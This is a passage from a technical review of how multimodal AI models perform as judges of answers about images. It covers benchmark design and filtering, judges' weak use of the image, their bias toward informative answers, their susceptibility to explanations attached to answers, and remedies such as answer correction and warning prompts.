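The way the pairs were selected exaggerates this contrast for Qwen2-VL. The 7-billion-parameter model was one of the four filters, so the test contains pairs chosen because that model failed on them, and almost any other model would do better. This explanation is weaker for Llama and Molmo, which weren't filters. The larger Llama scored 18.9 points higher than the smaller one on hallucination pairs and 5.1 points higher on reasoning pairs. The evidence that size helps perception more than reasoning is therefore stronger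 than the evidence that perception is the weaker ability.

### Why the error rates are not comparable

Suppose a judge is right on 95 per cent of perception pairs and 95 per cent of reasoning pairs. A researcher then filters the perception pairs, keeping only those that several similar judges got wrong, but keeps all the reasoning pairs. The judge might now score 25 per cent on perception and 95 per cent on reasoning, although it was equally good at both.

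Li and colleagues' results suggest how large this effect is. The Gemini models scored above 95 per cent on pairs drawn at random with the same mix of tasks. Even if all their errors had been on the general and hallucination pairs, which make up three-quarters of the test, the error rate on those pairs would have been below 7 per cent. On the filtered pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 49.2 per cent of the general pairs and 27.5 per cent of the hallucination pairs wrong.

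The filter also partly explains why so many judges, including LLaVA-OneVision-7B, scored below 50 per cent. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 19.1 per cent on hallucination pairs mostly because Li and colleagues selected pairs that models had judged wrongly.

The filtered pairs are still useful because people checked their labels, and the pairs show that many models make the same mistakes about what is in an image. But they cannot show how common those mistakes are, or whether they are more common than mistakes in reasoning.

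The reasoning score also has problems, because GPT-4o wrote some of the answers and drafted the labels. It scores 6.3 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on the reasoning pairs but 4.9 points lower on the hallucination pairs. If only one answer in a pair was correct, the answer key determined the label, so GPT-4o's draft can have had little effect. If both were correct, the annotators preferred the one with more complete and logical steps, and the draft could have influenced their choice.

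A wrong verdict on a reasoning pair may begin with a misread diagram. Li and colleagues deliberately chose MathVerse questions that rely heavily on the image, then counted every mistake on these pairs as a reasoning error. The 41.8 per cent therefore includes an unknown number of perception errors.

### The opposite result on Multimodal RewardBench

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multimodal RewardBench*. Their test has 5,211 pairs of answers, and they did not select pairs that judges get wrong. For most questions about mathematics and specialist knowledge, they had one model write ten answers and paired a right one with a wrong one, so that style would not reveal which was better. Experts then checked the working in the right answers and rejected about 40 per cent of them for flawed reasoning. For short visual questions, they paired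 the correct answer with an incorrect option or number.

They found that most judges struggled with reasoning and safety. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the eight judges and omits a category for pairs whose answers were both right or both wrong.

| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-90B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short visual questions | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
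| Correctness of long answers | 62.6 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| Specialist knowledge | 73.9 | 66.3 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 55.5 |
| Mathematics | 68.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 56.3 | 50.6 |
| Coding | 65.1 | 55.5 | 62.1 | 53.1 | 51.7 |
| Safety: bias | 76.8 | 94.5 | 74.8 | 52.0 | 20.9 |
| Safety: toxicity | 60.6 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 51.8 | 50.4 |

Perception errors seem harder to catch when more text surrounds them. GPT-4o does 20 points better on short visual questions than on mathematics, and on that comparison alone, reasoning looks much weaker. But the three best judges did worse on long answers than on mathematics, and about two-thirds of the long answers are detailed image captions. With a short visual question, the judge has one claim to check, so judging the answer is almost the same task as answering the question. In a caption, the judge has to find the false claim among many true ones.

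The coding category also mixes seeing and reasoning. In about half of its pairs, the task is to write the code that produces an equation, table or algorithm shown in a screenshot. A judge has to compare the symbols in the code with those in the image, which is largely careful reading.

The safety results are weak evidence about either ability. In the bias pairs, the question might be whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the right answer is "unclear". Llama-3.2-11B's 20.9 per cent probably reflects a preference for definite answers.

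The effect of model size is consistent with the VL-RewardBench results, but was found without a filter. The larger Llama model was 21.3 points more accurate than the smaller one on short visual questions, but only 5.7 points on mathematics and 1.4 on coding. On long answers it gained only 2.2 points, so the extra perceptual ability helped little when the judge had to find an error in a long text.

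### Planting one kind of error at a time

A fairer comparison would use similar answers and vary only the kind of error. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, did this in one part of M-JudgeBench, a test of 3,712 pairs. They chose fairly easy questions about images that several models had answered correctly. They then had a model add one flaw to an answer's reasoning but keep the final result correct. The flaw was a false statement about the image, a logical fallacy, or a minor slip such as a copying error. The judge was supposed to prefer the original answer, and most judges had to choose without writing out their reasoning.

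Of the 20 judges, 18 caught the false visual statements less often than the logical fallacies. The difference averaged 3.0 points. GPT-4o caught 90.3 per cent of the visual errors and 97.1 per cent of the logical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, catching 99.2 per cent of the visual errors and 97.5 per cent of the logical ones. These results are better evidence that perception is the weaker part than the VL-RewardBench error rates are, but the gap is small.

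The design may make visual errors unusually easy to catch, because the final result stays correct and a false statement about the image may contradict it. If an answer says there are two red cubes and two blue ones but gives a total of five, the judge can find the flaw without looking at the image. Park and colleagues let a false visual detail lead to a wrong conclusion, and their judges had more trouble with those answers than with ones that also contained bad reasoning.

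Other properties of the answers had much larger effects on M-JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly between two short solutions 87.2 per cent of the time when different models had written them, but 73.6 per cent of the time when both came from the same model. When the choice was between a bare correct answer and a detailed wrong solution, it was right only 23.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o only 4.4 per cent. Chen, Yao and colleagues built those pairs from questions that all their answer-writing models had failed, so the judges probably couldn't solve many of them either, and without a solution of their own they usually chose the more detailed answer.

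According to Wu's survey, VLRMBench tests judges separately on individual reasoning steps, whole outcomes and critiques that analyse errors. This can show at which step a judge goes wrong, but we would still need to know whether that step relied on the image to tell whether the error was in seeing or in reasoning.

Chen, Yao and colleagues conclude more broadly that judging accuracy depends strongly on how well the base model understands images and text. They point out that Qwen3-VL-8B, with no training as a judge, scored 50.8 per cent on M-JudgeBench and beat UnifiedReward, a trained judge that scored 48.0. But UnifiedReward's base model, the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 39.6 per cent. Using the newer base model therefore raised the score by about 11 points, and training the older one raised it by about 8, which supports both the view that base models set the limit and the view that training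 matters.

Chen, Yao and colleagues' training experiments also cast doubt on VL-RewardBench as a measure of perception. They fine-tuned an old model, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, on 142,000 comparisons from public collections. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 39.9 to 72.6 per cent, above the 65.8 that Li and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. On Multimodal RewardBench, excluding the safety pairs, it rose only from 57.0 to 62.3, and on M-JudgeBench it fell slightly. Chen, Yao and colleagues had removed questions that overlapped with the tests, but some of the training pairs came from the same collections as VL-RewardBench. The model probably learned which kinds of answer those collections mark as worse. If it had learned to see better than GPT-4o, its accuracy on the other two benchmarks would probably have risen more.

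### Current judges on Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) extended testing to answers that contain images. It has four tasks with 1,000 pairs each. In three, the judge compares images generated from a text prompt, edited versions of an image, or replies that mix text and images. The fourth is reasoning about images.

For the three generation tasks, nine models judged every pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues discarded pairs on which at least 90 per cent of the verdicts agreed. This removes easy pairs but, unlike the VL-RewardBench filter, doesn't select pairs that models get wrong. For reasoning, the better answer in each pair is correct, and three annotators found no major error in its working. The worse answer has either a wrong result or a right result with seriously flawed working. Human experts agree with the final labels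 more than 90 per cent of the time.

*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for newer models on two of the tasks. The table combines both sets of results, in per cent.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
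| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 68.5 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8 | 71.7 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 72.7 | 73.7 | – | – | – |

Kan and colleagues also list Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its two scores are identical to those of Gemini 3 Pro and may have been copied from the earlier work. GPT-5.4 appears to be worse than GPT-5, but the two groups may have used different prompts, so a gap of a few points means little. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives 70.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash on the text-to-image task. Developers have since released newer models, so the table probably understates what the best judges can now do.

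Specially trained judges can still compete with these general models. Kan and colleagues trained one judge for generated images and another for edited ones. Given a request and two images, each judge writes weighted criteria for the request, scores both images from 0 to 4 on every criterion, and prefers the image with the higher weighted total. At 9 billion parameters, training raised the score of the judge for generated images from 66.9 to 72.0 per cent, and that of the judge for edited images from 64.4 to 75.4 per cent.

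Reasoning was the weakest task for every judge in the table with scores on all four tasks, except Gemini 3 Pro, for which it was the strongest. Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.9 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on reasoning, but at most 3.9 points higher on the other tasks. The weakest task therefore depends on the judge, and reasoning can go from weakest to strongest in one model generation.

The reasoning task's name is again misleading. Hu and colleagues took 722 of its 1,000 pairs from BLINK and MindCube. BLINK asks about basic visual properties, such as which of two points is closer to the camera, and MindCube asks about the layout of a scene shown from a few viewpoints. A low score on these pairs could easily come from poor perception of space.

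Some of the errors come from a preference for images rather than from poor seeing or reasoning. When one answer in a reasoning pair contained an image and the other was text only, all the judges leaned towards the one with the image. GPT-5 was right 88.2 per cent of the time when the answer with the image was better and 38.9 per cent when the text-only answer was better. This accounts for only a small part of its difficulty with reasoning, since its score would be about 73 per cent without the mixed pairs, instead of 70.2.

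The similarity of the two candidates also matters, as it did on M-JudgeBench. Gemini 3 Pro judged 79.7 per cent of text-to-image pairs correctly when different models had made the images, but 70.4 per cent when one model had made both. Two images from the same model tend to differ in finer details, which the judge has to see to tell which image is better. On reasoning pairs, the gap was only about one percentage point.

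### When the encoder holds the information

When a judge misses an object, its visual encoder may still have registered it. *MJ1* cites *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu et al., 2025), which found that multimodal models do far worse than their own visual encoders on tasks that depend mainly on vision.

This comparison is possible because researchers can use an encoder's patch vectors without the language model. Suppose the task is to match the tip of a chair leg in one photograph with one of four marked points on a different chair in another. To test the encoder, a researcher takes the vector at the tip and picks the marked point with the most similar vector. To test the whole model, the researcher shows it both photographs and asks which point matches. If the vectors give the right match but the model picks the wrong one, the encoder had the information and the model failed to use it.

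The information could be lost between the encoder and the language model, for instance when Gemma 3 averages patch vectors into visual tokens. The language model could also receive the information but not use it. According to *MJ1*, Fu and others blame the language model for relying too much on language priors, the expectations it has learned from text. A model that counts two legs on a three-legged bird makes this kind of mistake, whether or not its encoder registered the third leg.

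The MJ1 paper also cites SparseVLM, a method for discarding unneeded visual tokens. The SparseVLM paper reports that the text largely determines which visual tokens receive attention. If the same holds for judges, a candidate answer that mentions sensor taps could draw attention to the taps and away from the number of sinks. This is a guess, since neither paper tested it on judges.

Li, Fan and colleagues' linear head and Flex-Judge's text-only training both brought gains without changing the encoder, which also suggests that models hold visual information they don't use.

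This complicates the distinction between a judge that can't see something and a judge that doesn't use what it sees. Park and colleagues used a direct question to tell them apart, but the language model also writes the answer to that question. Some of the misreadings they counted may therefore be cases where the encoder captured the information and the language model didn't use it. In those cases a better encoder would help little, and a developer would do better to train the language model to rely on the image. It is harder to establish how much the encoder captures when the task is counting objects or reading small print, because comparing two vectors doesn't give the answer.

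## Whether verdicts follow the image or the text

If a judge has visual information that it doesn't use, its verdicts must depend on something else, most likely the wording of the answers. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested this by having judges choose between two answers to a question about an image without showing them the image. The judges were almost as accurate as when they could see it.

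### Judging without the image

Zou and colleagues define the image reliance score as the accuracy a judge gains from having the image:

$$\text{IRS} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with image}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without image}}$$

They measured it on MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench, after correcting what they considered wrong labels in both sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the score in percentage points.

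| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | IRS | VL-RewardBench, with image | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 1.0 | 61.1 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 2.0 | 56.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 65.3 | 2.8 | 59.5 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 2.9 | 44.8 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | −1.0 | 48.8 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | −0.1 | 56.0 | 1.9 |

No judge gained as much as 3 points on the first set or 5 on the second when given the image, and two did slightly worse with it on the first set.

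### A preference for the more informative answer

Zou and colleagues think the judges are distracted by informativeness, which is how much an answer adds to the shortest sufficient reply, such as explanations or background facts. In one example, the judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park. The first answer is that the image doesn't show the name, and the second is a name supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge picked the second, although the judge itself answered correctly when asked the question directly.

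To measure the preference, they had GPT-4o read each pair without the image and pick the more informative answer. Its choices matched those of human annotators on 91 of 100 pairs from one set and 94 of 100 from the other. They then split the pairs according to whether the better answer, as labelled by people, was also the more informative one. Informativeness bias is the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two groups:

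$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{better answer is more informative}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{better answer is less informative}}$$

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right in 85.3 per cent of cases where people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3 per cent of cases where they didn't, a bias of 59.0 points. It therefore chose the more informative answer 85.3 per cent of the time when people preferred it and 73.7 per cent of the time when they didn't, a difference of less than 12 points.

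The measure treats the two groups as equally difficult, which they may not be. When the more informative answer is the worse one, its mistake is often a single false detail in a long, otherwise accurate text, which judges find hard to catch. Some of the bias could therefore come from poor perception. People may also prefer a shorter answer for reasons other than accuracy.

More informative answers tend to be longer, so the bias might reflect a preference for length. To check, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and extra words that added no information, then kept the pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than five words. The table shows informativeness bias in percentage points before and after this change.

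| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, before | After | VL-RewardBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

Most of the bias remained, so length can't be the whole explanation. But padding also makes an answer repetitive. A judge that penalizes repetition would mark down the padded answer, usually the less informative one, and this would keep the measured bias high.

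Zou and colleagues also claim that judges choose the wrong answer while knowing the right one, but they give only examples, not a rate. Park and colleagues found that their two untrained judges misjudged 14 to 16 per cent of pairs after answering the direct question correctly. One of Zou and colleagues' examples doesn't fit their claim well. When asked directly, GPT-4o read a title at the top of the left page of an open book. When it judged a long answer that put the title on the right page, it wrote that the title was on the right. The answer seems to have changed GPT-4o's description of the image, so it is doubtful that the model still knew the correct page when it judged the answer.

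### What a small image reliance score shows

In 68 per cent of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, the better answer was also the more informative one, so a program that always picked the more informative answer would score 68 per cent without seeing the image. None of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested in the ordinary way scored higher, even with the image. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.6 per cent.

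So a judge can reach a typical score on this test from text alone. But this doesn't explain why the image helped so little, because the image could still have corrected the verdict on the remaining 32 per cent of pairs. Judges that read images well and used what they saw would have had much higher reliance scores.

A judge that uses the image can still score low, for at least two reasons. It may misread the image, or the image may correct some verdicts and spoil others. If adding the image changes 20 verdicts in 100, correcting 11 and spoiling 9, the score is only 2 points.

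The score also depends on which pairs are in the test. On both sets that Zou and colleagues used, the image helped more with pairs where the less informative answer was better. Removing the image also increased judges' preference for the more informative answer by up to 18.6 points, so they were evidently using the image to some extent.

### Changing the image instead of removing it

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, criticise the image reliance score on similar grounds. They point out that in curated pairs the answer that matches the image is usually also the more fluent one. They also argue that removing an image mixes up a judge's reaction to having no image with its reaction to what an image shows. In their trials, four commercial judges changed their verdict on 77 per cent of items when the image was blank and 57 per cent when it was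 the wrong image. Four open models changed theirs more often with the wrong image (41 per cent) than with a blank one (24 per cent).

Their alternative is to keep the text fixed and edit the image so that a false statement becomes true. Suppose a bar in a chart stands at 30 and the answer's reasoning says 40. A judge that relies on the chart should reject the reasoning, then accept it once the bar has been redrawn at 40. The score subtracts the verdict changes that occur when the image is merely saved again with its content intact:

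$$\text{VGS} = P(\text{verdict changes after the edit}) - P(\text{verdict changes after re-saving})$$

A judge that never uses the image gets a Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) of 0, but so does one that uses it and fails to detect the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore also measure how often the judge, given the original image, rates correct reasoning above a copy with one false visual claim. The two texts are equally fluent, so a judge that has no access to the image should do this at most about half the time.

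Khanbayov and Kurban ran both tests on nine judges and four datasets. In 27 of the 36 combinations, the judge picked out the false claim more than half the time, so most of the judges were using the image on most of the datasets. But their verdicts often did not follow the edits. On the two larger datasets, Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that a typical judge acted on only 54 per cent of the edits to details it could read in the original. The estimate assumes that a verdict depends on one visual detail, which isn't always true of real judges.

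The most extreme case is Llama-3.2-11B, which detected the false claim on each of 22 science questions but had a VGS of zero. An auditor who saw only the VGS would have concluded that the model ignored the image. The two results differ partly because a judge's score can change without crossing the threshold between rejecting and accepting, as Khanbayov and Kurban found on this dataset.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest judge in the main test, had the highest average VGS, 0.70, and detected 87 per cent of the false claims. Qwen3-VL-8B, tested separately, did much worse on charts. It rated the correct reasoning higher only 21 per cent of the time, with ties counted as failures, and had a VGS of 0.04. Neither measure reliably predicted which judges would choose well among several answers to chart questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average VGS of only 0.20 but picked a visually wrong answer least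 often, in 11 per cent of cases.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called BIRCH, which makes the judge correct the answers before it compares them:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, fixes mistakes and removes unsupported claims, with a note explaining each removal. In one example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" because the image doesn't reveal the model.
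2. It merges the two corrected answers into one text, the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

The model does the first two steps in a single response, so BIRCH needs one extra call. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the extra call raised the time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

In a simpler method, the judge writes its own answer without seeing the candidates, then uses it as the reference. Lin and colleagues tested a similar method, self-reference, on text. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy (%) on MLLM-as-a-Judge with each of the two methods.

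| Method | All pairs | Better answer is more informative | Better answer is less informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 |

When GPT-4o used its own answer as a reference, it chose the more informative answer about 5 points less often in both groups, but it did not get much better at telling when the informative answer was wrong. The method penalises true details that the reference omits. In one case, the reference correctly identified some no-entry signs, and the judge marked down an answer for also saying where the signs stood.

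BIRCH improved accuracy in both groups. Its anchor covers the details in both candidates, so the judge can check each detail. This replaces a broad question about the image with narrow ones, such as whether the aircraft is identifiable, which models often answer better.

BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points across eight judges and both test sets. Llama-3.2-90B gained the most, rising from 65.3 to 75.1 per cent on MLLM-as-a-Judge, while the older LLaVA models gained about 3 points. A judge can correct only the mistakes it can detect, so weaker models should benefit less if the first view is right. But the stronger models improved without any training, which supports the second view, that judges have ability they don't use.

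The candidate answers can still mislead the judge while it writes the anchor. In one case, a chart showed that a TikTok user had 5,200 million likes, and the longer of two answers gave 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied 5.2 million into the anchor and then chose the answer that matched it. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was right on fewer than half of the pairs in which the less informative answer was better.

### Adding an explanation to a fixed answer

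An informative answer differs from a plain one in many ways, including what it claims. To isolate the effect of supporting text, Cai and colleagues kept the answer fixed and varied only the explanation attached to it. The main part of their test set, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), has 180 image questions with one candidate answer each. They gave this part to 14 judges.

GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, along with supporting explanations of 80 to 100 words. Some explanations were plain justifications written after the answer, some were the reasoning it produced along with the answer, and others were rewritten to be persuasive. The judges always saw the image but never the correct answer. The table shows the judges' average rejection rates.

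| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Reasoning | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

Plain justifications lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 points, and reasoning lowered it by 13.8. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective, so a policy wouldn't need to learn rhetoric to benefit from this weakness. A judge even accepted 36 to 39 per cent of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" once they came with a plausible explanation.

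The judges' verdicts clearly depended on whether the explanation fitted the answer, which is easier to check than whether it fits the image. Generic text about having examined the image carefully made the judges slightly stricter on average. Reasoning borrowed from a different question raised their rejection of wrong answers to 74.5 per cent and of right answers to 54.0 per cent.

These results may help explain informativeness bias. Without explanations, the judges accepted right answers 19.1 points more often than wrong ones. Adding a plain justification to only the wrong answers would shrink that gap to 6.4 points, leaving a bare right answer with little advantage over an explained wrong one. The judges in JUPE rated answers one at a time, so this is only a rough guide to how they would compare two.

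### Separating leniency from poor judgement

Judges rejected fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, so they may have become more lenient without becoming worse at telling the two apart. Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to distinguish greater leniency from poorer discrimination. The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is correct, and that the judge accepts the answer if the evidence exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the amount of evidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another, of equal width, for wrong ones.

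Discriminability, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The decision criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. Write $W$ for the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and $R$ for the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

$$d' = z(W) - z(R), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(W) + z(R)\big]$$

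The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A $d'$ of 0 means the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A lower $c$ means the judge needs less evidence to accept an answer.

Without explanations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5 per cent of wrong answers and 9.5 per cent of right ones, which gives $d' = 0.29 - (-1.31) = 1.60$. Qwen3-VL-2B rejected more of the wrong answers, 66.7 per cent, but also rejected 60.7 per cent of the right ones. Its $d'$ is only $0.43 - 0.27 = 0.16$, meaning it could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. By the same calculation, the two judges reacted differently to plain justifications.

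| Judge | Explanation | Wrong rejected (%) | Right rejected (%) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 61.5 | 9.5 | 1.60 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain | 67.7 | 10.7 | 1.70 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | None | 66.7 | 60.7 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Plain | 27.1 | 23.8 | 0.10 | −0.66 |

Qwen3-VL-2B went from strict to lenient, but its discriminability hardly changed because it was already so low. Most of the judges also became more lenient, but by smaller amounts. Averaged over all 14, the criterion fell by 0.39 with plain justifications and persuasive arguments, and by 0.45 with reasoning.

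With explanations, mean discriminability ($d'$) rose by between 0.04 and 0.09 from about 0.6, too little to distinguish from no change. But the 95 per cent interval for the change with plain justifications runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so explanations could have made judges moderately better or worse at telling right from wrong without the test detecting it. Overall accuracy barely reflects the change in leniency, since it fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3 per cent to between 56.4 and 56.7.

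Twelve of the 14 judges became more lenient. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, both recent commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also among the best judges in the test, but Luna was not. It answered only 47.2 per cent of the questions itself, and its discriminability ($d'$) without explanations was 0.17, about the same as that of Qwen3-VL-2B. Luna's $d'$ improved with plain justifications, but it also improved with generic text that didn't support the answer, so the content of the explanations can't account for all of the improvement.

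On a second set of 120 questions about everyday scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Luna each lost at most 4.2 points in rejecting wrong answers, while the open models lost an average of 20.3. Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges at the lowest reasoning setting available, so the results may understate how well those models reject wrong answers when allowed more reasoning.

### What the judges gain from the image

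Cai and colleagues also replaced the images with blank ones for 11 of the judges, with and without explanations. Discriminability was lower with blank images in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition. The judges therefore still get useful information from the image, even though explanations sway them.

Judges vary widely in how much they gain from the image. Without explanations, the 11 judges rejected 42.6 per cent of wrong answers and 25.9 per cent of right ones when they had the real image. With a blank image, they rejected 59.9 per cent of wrong answers and 54.3 per cent of right ones. On equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their accuracy would be about 58 per cent with the image and 53 per cent without it, a gain of 5 or 6 points. That is not much more than the reliance scores that Zou and colleagues found. The text alone was nearly useless here, so answers that the text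 gives away can't explain the small gain. A more likely reason is that most of these judges couldn't answer the questions reliably even with the image. Gemini 3 Flash, which answered the most questions correctly, gained 15 points by the same calculation.

Some judges accepted explanations of blank images. Given a blank image and a plain justification, Gemma 3-27B rejected only 11.5 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 30.2 per cent when given the real image. Qwen3-VL-32B instead rejected more than 80 per cent of answers, right or wrong, which is sensible when there is nothing to check them against.

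Directing a judge to part of the image can make its verdicts worse. In the everyday scenes, plain justifications lowered the share of wrong answers that judges rejected from 73.0 to 57.5 per cent. Drawing a red box around the object that the answer named lowered it further, to 50.3 per cent, even though the box marked the wrong object. The judges apparently treated the box as more support for the answer.

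### When the judge can answer the question

On the 70 easy questions in JUPE, judges sometimes approved wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly themselves. Without explanations, they approved an answer that contradicted their own in at least 9 per cent of cases. With persuasive explanations, they accepted about 23 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers but got only 7 per cent of the questions wrong themselves, so they contradicted their own answers in at least 16 per cent of cases. Of the 14 judges, 11 rejected fewer wrong answers when explanations were included.

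Knowing the answer helped, since rejection of wrong answers fell by roughly 7 points on the easy questions and by 12.5 on the harder ones. But it wasn't enough for some judges. Gemma 3-4B answered 92.4 per cent of the easy questions correctly, yet it rejected only about 57 per cent of the wrong answers when they came with persuasive explanations. This is good evidence for the second view.

On the main set, shared error may have added to the problem. Without explanations, GPT-5.4 mini rejected only 17.7 per cent of its own wrong answers, while the 14 judges rejected 42.4 per cent of them on average. Shared error could explain this gap, but so could GPT-5.4 mini being a lenient judge in general.

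A smaller test by Cai and colleagues helps to separate general leniency from shared error. They had eight of the judges assess 50 right and 50 wrong answers by Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini rejected 28.0 per cent of the wrong answers, still the lowest rate of the eight, so it is lenient towards other models too. But its rejection rate for its own wrong answers had been about 10 points lower. Gemini 3 Flash showed nearly the same difference, rejecting 31.2 per cent of its own wrong answers and 40.6 per cent of GPT-5.4 mini's. The other six judges rejected similar shares of both models' wrong answers, about 47 per cent on average, so neither set seems to have been much easier to judge. This evidence of shared error is only suggestive, because a difference of 10 points in the smaller test amounts to about five of the 50 wrong answers.

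### Warning the judge

Cai and colleagues tried five remedies, each a single sentence added to the judging prompt. The table gives average rejection rates for ten judges shown persuasive explanations.

| Prompt | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no explanation | 40.2 | 22.5 |
| Ordinary prompt, with explanation | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4 | 14.3 |
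| Determine your own answer first | 27.5 | 13.3 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3 | 11.7 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2 | 11.2 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2 | 11.8 |

Asking the judges to be cautious worked best, but nearly three-quarters of the average benefit came from two models, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B. With the instruction, Gemma 3-12B rejected 22.7 percentage points more of the wrong answers, but also 15 points more of the right ones. InternVL3.5-8B rejected slightly fewer wrong answers than it did without the instruction. A developer could use such an instruction to make a lenient judge stricter, but would have to test it on that judge.

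The weak result for "determine your own answer first" is little evidence about whether solving before judging works. The same prompt instructed the judge to output only a letter for its verdict, so it could not write down its own answer and compare it with the candidate.

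## Whether a written critique improves the verdict

A judge that may output only a letter has to count the sinks in an image, compare the count with two answers and choose between them before it writes anything. If it writes a critique first, it can take these steps one at a time. Once it has written "three sinks", it can use those tokens when it checks each answer. A critique could therefore improve the verdict even if the judge extracts no more information from the image.

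The same mechanism can do harm. If the judge miscounts and writes "two sinks", the rest of the critique depends on that error, and nothing forces the judge to check the count again. If a verdict rests on five statements, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, all five are right in only $0.95^5$, or about 77 per cent, of critiques.

Small judge models seem to benefit from writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on text-only tasks. Reasoning first made them about 10 points more accurate and took less than twice the computation. Giving them worked examples instead helped less and took more than eight times the computation.

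For multimodal judges, the benefit of reasoning depends on model size. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of how well judges follow several criteria, compared judges with and without reasoning. One of them, InternVL3.5, has reasoning that can be turned on or off without changing its parameters. At 8 billion parameters, reasoning improved every measure. Larger models gained little, and reasoning may have strengthened their biases. The gains were larger for answers that can be checked than for open-ended ones.

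### Training a judge to reason

These comparisons leave open whether the critique itself improves the verdict or whether learning to write critiques improves the model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, provide evidence on both. They started from UnifiedReward, a trained judge that gives its verdict with little or no reasoning. Their version, UnifiedReward-Think, scores both candidates out of ten on criteria such as factual correctness and clarity, adds up the scores and picks the higher total. They trained it in three stages:

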